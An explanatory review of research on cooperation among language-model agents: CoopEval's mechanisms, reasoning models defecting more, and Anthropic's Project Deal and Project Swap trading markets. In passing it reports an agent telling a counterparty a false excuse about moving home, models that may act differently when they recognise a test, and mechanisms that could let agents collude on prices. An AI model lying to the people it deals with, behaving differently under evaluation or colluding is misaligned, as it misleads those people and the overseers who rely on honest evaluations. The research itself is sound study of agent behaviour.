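A pair can have a high average score even when the split is uneven. In Trust, the second player's choice only moves points from one player to the other. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20 points, and the pair still scores a perfect 1. Contracts can also move points between players. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, more than full cooperation alone would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. In Public Goods, Claude averaged 0.85 points (±0.62) under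 contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, although its average is very uncertain. CoopEval describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Most agents could design a workable mediator or contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Trust, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In Public Goods, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Because the agents vote on the proposals, one good proposal is often enough for the whole group.

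### What happens when partners change

Cooperation was 0.587 when agents played the same partner repeatedly. When they met a new partner each round, it fell to 0.321 if they saw the partner's record and 0.227 if they saw a longer version of it. In the first round of Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma, before anyone had a record, every model except the two Gemini agents defected 50–100% of the time. Agents also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history.

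More information made the results worse. In a further test on the Prisoner's Dilemma, scores rose when the models saw two rounds of history instead of three, from 0.41 to 0.49 with the simpler record and from 0.36 to 0.54 with the longer one. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that the effect of a long history depends heavily on the model. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99.1% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it saw one past round, but in only 25.3% when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models cooperated nearly every time, however much history they saw.

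Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that agents find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. Agents can read the new payoffs directly from a contract, but they have to interpret a record. They also had no way to agree on what counts as a bad record, for example whether defecting against a known defector should count against an agent. A reputation system with a shared rule for judging records might do better.

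### When users switch to the agents that earn most

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually moved to agents with higher payoffs. All six agents start with equal shares of the population, and their models stay the same throughout. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent's share grows if it earns more than average against the current mix and shrinks if it earns less.

Without a mechanism, this pressure eliminates GPT-4o, the only agent that often cooperates, and the average score falls from 0.072 to 0.021. With a mechanism, the score rises to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediation and 0.999 for contracts. Defecting no longer gives an agent an advantage, so the agents that defect lose users. CoopEval does not run this simulation for reputation, where an agent's payoff depends on a series of partners.

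Selection also removes agents that profit from others' mistakes. In one simulation of Public Goods with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the equal mix but the second-lowest against the final population. The simulation only changes the proportions of six existing agents, so it can't show whether the mechanisms would withstand a new agent trained to exploit them.

### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

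Two studies from 2025 found that models that reason before they answer cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of related models, with one reasoning and one non-reasoning model in each pair. In its public goods game, four players each have 100 points to keep or contribute. Contributions are doubled and divided equally among the players, so each contributed point returns half a point to the player who gave it. Each model played each game 100 times, once per trial.

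| Cooperation rate, without / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but only slightly for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated to begin with. Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o in the public goods game, where its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write out its reasoning in 15 steps. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", a goal that was not in the prompt.

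Groups of four agents then played for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by contributing less, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute to a common pot, which grew by 60% before it was shared. They could also join a group that let members spend one token to give another member one token or take away three. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone contributed nothing.

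| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every model without reasoning. Within o3-mini, though, more reasoning went with larger contributions and lower payoffs, so a group can contribute more while becoming less efficient. Punishment may explain this, since each token spent on it destroys four tokens in total, and o3-mini punished more, relative to rewarding, at higher reasoning settings.

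Later evidence doesn't show that reasoning consistently reduces cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Between generations, small OpenAI models became less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became more cooperative. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash earned similar payoffs with and without reasoning.

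Affonso also found that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. So an agent's cooperation rate in a social dilemma is a poor guide to how it will negotiate.

### Worse agents, or agents that follow their payoffs?

In a single round of CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects is following its prompt. By Sourbut and colleagues' measures, two agents that defect have full individual capability and no collective capability. With the same instruction, the same agents cooperated in most cases once a contract or mediator made cooperation serve their own interests. They usually justified their choices by their own payoffs or by what a rational opponent would do. This is good evidence that the newer models respond to incentives and have no general tendency to defect.

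Reasoning models also respond to how a partner behaves. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Their average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones.

The 2025 studies are harder to explain this way, because their prompts gave the agents no goal. Li and Shirado told the agents that "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" were uncertain. If a model keeps its points under that prompt, the selfish goal came from the model. The o1 agents also played repeatedly with the same group but didn't build cooperation, which would have earned each of them more points.

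*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied a setting where agents lose nothing by helping, so payoffs can't explain a refusal to help. In its private reasoning, o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, although the environment had no market. GPT-4.1 mini rarely reasoned this way but still did badly because it lacked competence.

Agents may also cooperate without an incentive to do so. Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding talk because defecting remains the better choice after any conversation. Yet *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview went from no cooperation to perfect coordination once they could exchange non-binding messages. Agents that cooperate this way have no protection against one that promises to cooperate and then defects.

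### The objection to famous games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more experiments with games like the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The games are much simpler than real interactions, and models have probably read about them in training. Irrelevant changes of wording can alter what a model does. An agent that pursues its goal poorly may appear to cooperate when it is only confused. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

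CoopEval illustrates two of these problems. Its prompts leave out the games' names and call the actions A0 and A1, but in a published example Gemini 3 Flash identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was always better, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so some of its apparent cooperation was a mistake.

Other research supports the concern about wording. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that a prompt's framing, including its language, can change cooperation by about as much as switching models does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-3.5's choices depended strongly on whether the prompt described the other player as a friend or a diplomatic counterpart. The choices of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 depended more on the payoffs.

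The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes testing separate properties instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when that leaves it worse off, looks for deals that benefit everyone, or is easy to exploit. Researchers could test each property in many different tasks and then use complete games to check their predictions. This would help explain why an agent cooperates, but researchers would first have to define the properties well and show that they predict outcomes.

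The objection applies more to treating a cooperation rate as a measure of a model's character than to CoopEval's comparison of mechanisms, which keeps the models and games the same. Familiarity could still favour some mechanisms, since repeated dilemmas are much better known than mediators. But mediation outscored repetition, even though Tewolde and colleagues know of no earlier test of mediation with language models.

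Platform designers can therefore learn from CoopEval whether self-interested agents can use a given arrangement to reach an outcome they all prefer. The results apply when agents know all the payoffs, can transfer points, and have a program that enforces what they sign. ContractSim had no such enforcement, and its agents often broke their agreements. Tewolde cautions that the scores describe particular versions of each mechanism, and that mechanisms that help agents cooperate may also help them collude.

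The Traveler's Dilemma already illustrates that risk. In its story, the players are two sellers setting prices, and they get a perfect score when both charge the highest price.

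## Trading for real people: Project Deal and Project Swap

CoopEval's designers chose the payoffs and told every agent what each outcome was worth. An agent that trades for a real person has to find out what the person wants, and the person may never have thought about what a second-hand snowboard, for example, is worth to them. The agent can therefore bargain well and still get something the person doesn't want.

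In Sourbut and colleagues' delegation games, this would count as poor alignment between an agent and its principal rather than a lack of skill. Benchmarks that give agents their values in the prompt can't measure that loss. Anthropic ran two markets for its staff in which the loss could occur.

### One market, run four times

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for whatever the person had bought and sold. The market worked as follows:

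1. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave.
2. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent.
3. The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging platform. The channel gave them turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal.
4. The agents finished all their trading without consulting the people they represented.
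5. The participants met and exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only the deals in Run A were real, but participants didn't learn this until they had completed a survey about all four runs.

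In Run A, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. These totals don't show how efficient the trading was, because Anthropic reports neither an estimate of the largest possible gain nor results from a market in which the employees traded for themselves. Anthropic also asked participants whether they would pay for such a service, and 46% said yes, which suggests that the agents at least saved them some effort.

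One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but a second snowboard is worth little to someone who has one. A short interview can miss facts like this, and the agent could not ask him before buying.

### What people gained from a stronger agent

Anthropic assigned the models at random in Runs B and C, so differences between Opus and Haiku users in those runs are good evidence of the models' effect. The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

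| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other (44 items) | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus was the seller, all four runs | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus was the buyer, all four runs | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

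The last two rows come from a regression on all 782 deals, which compares prices for the same item and controls for the other party's model. These differences are sizeable for a market with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05. The average participant made between five and six deals per run. Someone who sold three items and bought three would have been about $15 better off with Opus. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

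Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression estimate for the effect of the buyer's model. The raw averages may compare different items, so the regression is a better guide, but it could still overstate Opus's skill at haggling if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

The price differences don't measure joint surplus, since the extra $27 for the bike came from the buyer. The additional deals could have created value, but Opus users may have beaten Haiku users to the same items. The deal counts somewhat support the second explanation. Runs B, C and D produced 596 deals, an average of about 199. Unless Run D had more than 224 deals, the mixed markets averaged at least as many as the all-Opus market in Run A.

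Project Deal therefore shows that a stronger agent gets more for its user, as Zhang and colleagues found in controlled games. It provides little evidence that a market full of stronger agents creates more value.

### Did people notice they had a weaker agent?

In the survey, participants ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. Opus users also rated their deals 0.217 points higher on a seven-point satisfaction scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fairness ratings were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 means fair to both sides. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, and warns that the same could happen in real markets.

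The survey was too small to settle this, since 17 out of 28 is compatible with a true preference for Opus anywhere from about 42% to 76%. A person might also prefer one set of trades because it includes an item they like, even if the prices are worse. Goods changed hands only in the all-Opus run, so nobody experienced the results of a deal that Haiku made.

The fairness average could also hide a real difference. Each end of the scale marks a deal as unfair to a different party. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who paid too much for one item and sold another for too little would give ratings on opposite sides of 4, which would cancel out in the average.

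### How much the instructions mattered

Some participants wanted a friendly agent, while one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their initial asking prices were also about $26 higher. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant effect on selling prices. Aggressive instructions didn't significantly change the likelihood of a sale either. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

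These estimates are too imprecise to show that instructions don't matter. The p-value of 0.778 for aggressive buyers implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction, so these buyers may have saved as much as Opus buyers did. People also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random.

Most of these instructions concerned tone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, entrants wrote entire strategies for one model, and the agents' deal rates differed widely. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is also in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

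### Swapping books, with a check on what the agents knew

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books. Project Deal had no such record of people's preferences to compare with their agents' estimates.

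The agents ordered 61% of pairs of books the same way their users did, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is much closer to guessing than to full knowledge. Given two random books, an agent with this accuracy would choose the one its user liked less about four times in ten.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the markets fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. The final distribution of books can't show this by itself, because poor trading and poor information can produce equally bad results.

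A made-up example with three readers shows why. Each reader gets 8 points from their favourite book, 4 from their second choice and nothing from the book they brought:

| Reader | Brings | Favourite | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | novel | thriller | biography |
| Ben | biography | novel | thriller |
| Cara | thriller | biography | novel |

There are six ways to give three books to three people, one each. A program can score all six and find that the best one gives everyone their favourite, for a total of 24 points. With ten people and ten books there are more than 3.6 million ways, but standard algorithms can find the best one without checking them all.

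Suppose the agents know these preferences, but stop after Ana swaps her novel for Ben's biography. Ana then has 4 points, Ben has 8 and Cara has none, for a total of 12. Ana and Cara could both have gained by swapping, so the missing 12 points are due to poor trading.

Now suppose the agents have Ana's first and second choices the wrong way round, and Ben's too. Ana again swaps her novel for Ben's biography, and Ben then swaps the novel for Cara's thriller. All three end up with their second choice, so the total is again 12. Judged by the agents' mistaken beliefs, though, the result is worth 20 points, the most any distribution could be worth. The agents traded perfectly given what they believed, so all the missing points are due to poor information.

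A better negotiator would help if the agents stopped trading too soon, but not if they were pursuing the wrong books. A longer interview might help in the second case, although it would take more of the person's time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists who study markets for AI agents, describe this as a trade-off between the quality of decisions and the effort that users save. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) argues that the main constraint on market design has shifted from the speed of traders to how much participants can report about what they want.

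Rankings show which book a person prefers but not by how much, so the 8 and 4 points in the example are an assumption. Rankings are enough to check whether a distribution is Pareto-efficient, but to calculate what share of the possible gains a market reached, someone has to assign points to the ranks.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because Anthropic changed the instructions itself instead of comparing people who had chosen different ones. The result applies only to the instructions Anthropic tried.

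### Colleagues trading cheap goods

Both projects tested Anthropic's models on Anthropic's staff. Project Deal's participants had volunteered to let an AI spend their money, and they knew they would meet their trading partners afterwards. One told Claude it was important to seem "nice and not a haggler". The median price was $12, so nobody had much reason to bluff. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive and that agents working for companies might face very different incentives.

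The agents made false statements even in this friendly setting. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for replying late and falsely blamed a move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. This did no harm, but a false claim about a bike's condition could lead someone to accept a bad deal.

### A simulated market with hundreds of businesses

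*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, tested agents in a larger, simulated market without real people. Assistant agents act for customers, and service agents act for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, with preferences and menus that the researchers generated. Assistants search for businesses, exchange messages, receive proposals and pay.

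Each assistant has a full description of its customer's needs, so it cannot lose value by misunderstanding its user as the agents in Project Swap could. It has to find out what the businesses offer. A customer asks for one to three menu items and one or two amenities, such as live music, and the deal has to include all of them:

customer's utility = value of the order × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the deal meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items, so if a dish costs $11 on average, a suitable order is worth $22. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant that meets every requirement gets $13 of utility. If the customer instead pays $8 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating, the utility is −$8. Consumer welfare is the total utility from all purchases.

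Consumer welfare leaves out what the businesses gain, so it differs from joint surplus. A higher price lowers consumer welfare even though the restaurant receives the money, but a purchase that doesn't meet the customer's needs wastes the value of the order at any price.

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with three simple rules and with the best possible result, in which every customer buys from the cheapest suitable business. The rules were:

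- pick at random among businesses that sell the right items
- pick the cheapest of those businesses, ignoring amenities
- pick at random among businesses that have both the items and the amenities

Six proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than the first two rules with an ordinary text search. When the search supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the third rule and came close to the best possible total. These two models therefore had more trouble finding suitable businesses than choosing among them. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, did badly with either search, and sometimes stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without comparing them.

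### The first offer usually wins

Longer lists of search results made the assistants' choices worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

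Part of the reason may be that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as making a better offer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that assistants with more search results contact more unsuitable businesses, so an early proposal is more likely to be poor.

If an assistant accepts the first suitable meal at $12 and misses a later offer at $9, the customer pays $3 more, which goes to the restaurant. If the first meal doesn't meet the customer's needs, the customer and restaurant together lose all the value a suitable order would have created. The bias toward first offers also gives businesses a reason to compete on speed instead of price or quality.

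In Project Deal, an agent couldn't get ahead by replying faster, because the channel assigned turns at random. Aldridge reviews another remedy from financial exchanges, the batch auction, which collects orders over a short interval and processes them together but slows price discovery. A marketplace for agents could likewise hold all proposals until a deadline. It might also need to shuffle them, in case a model favours whichever offer it reads first.
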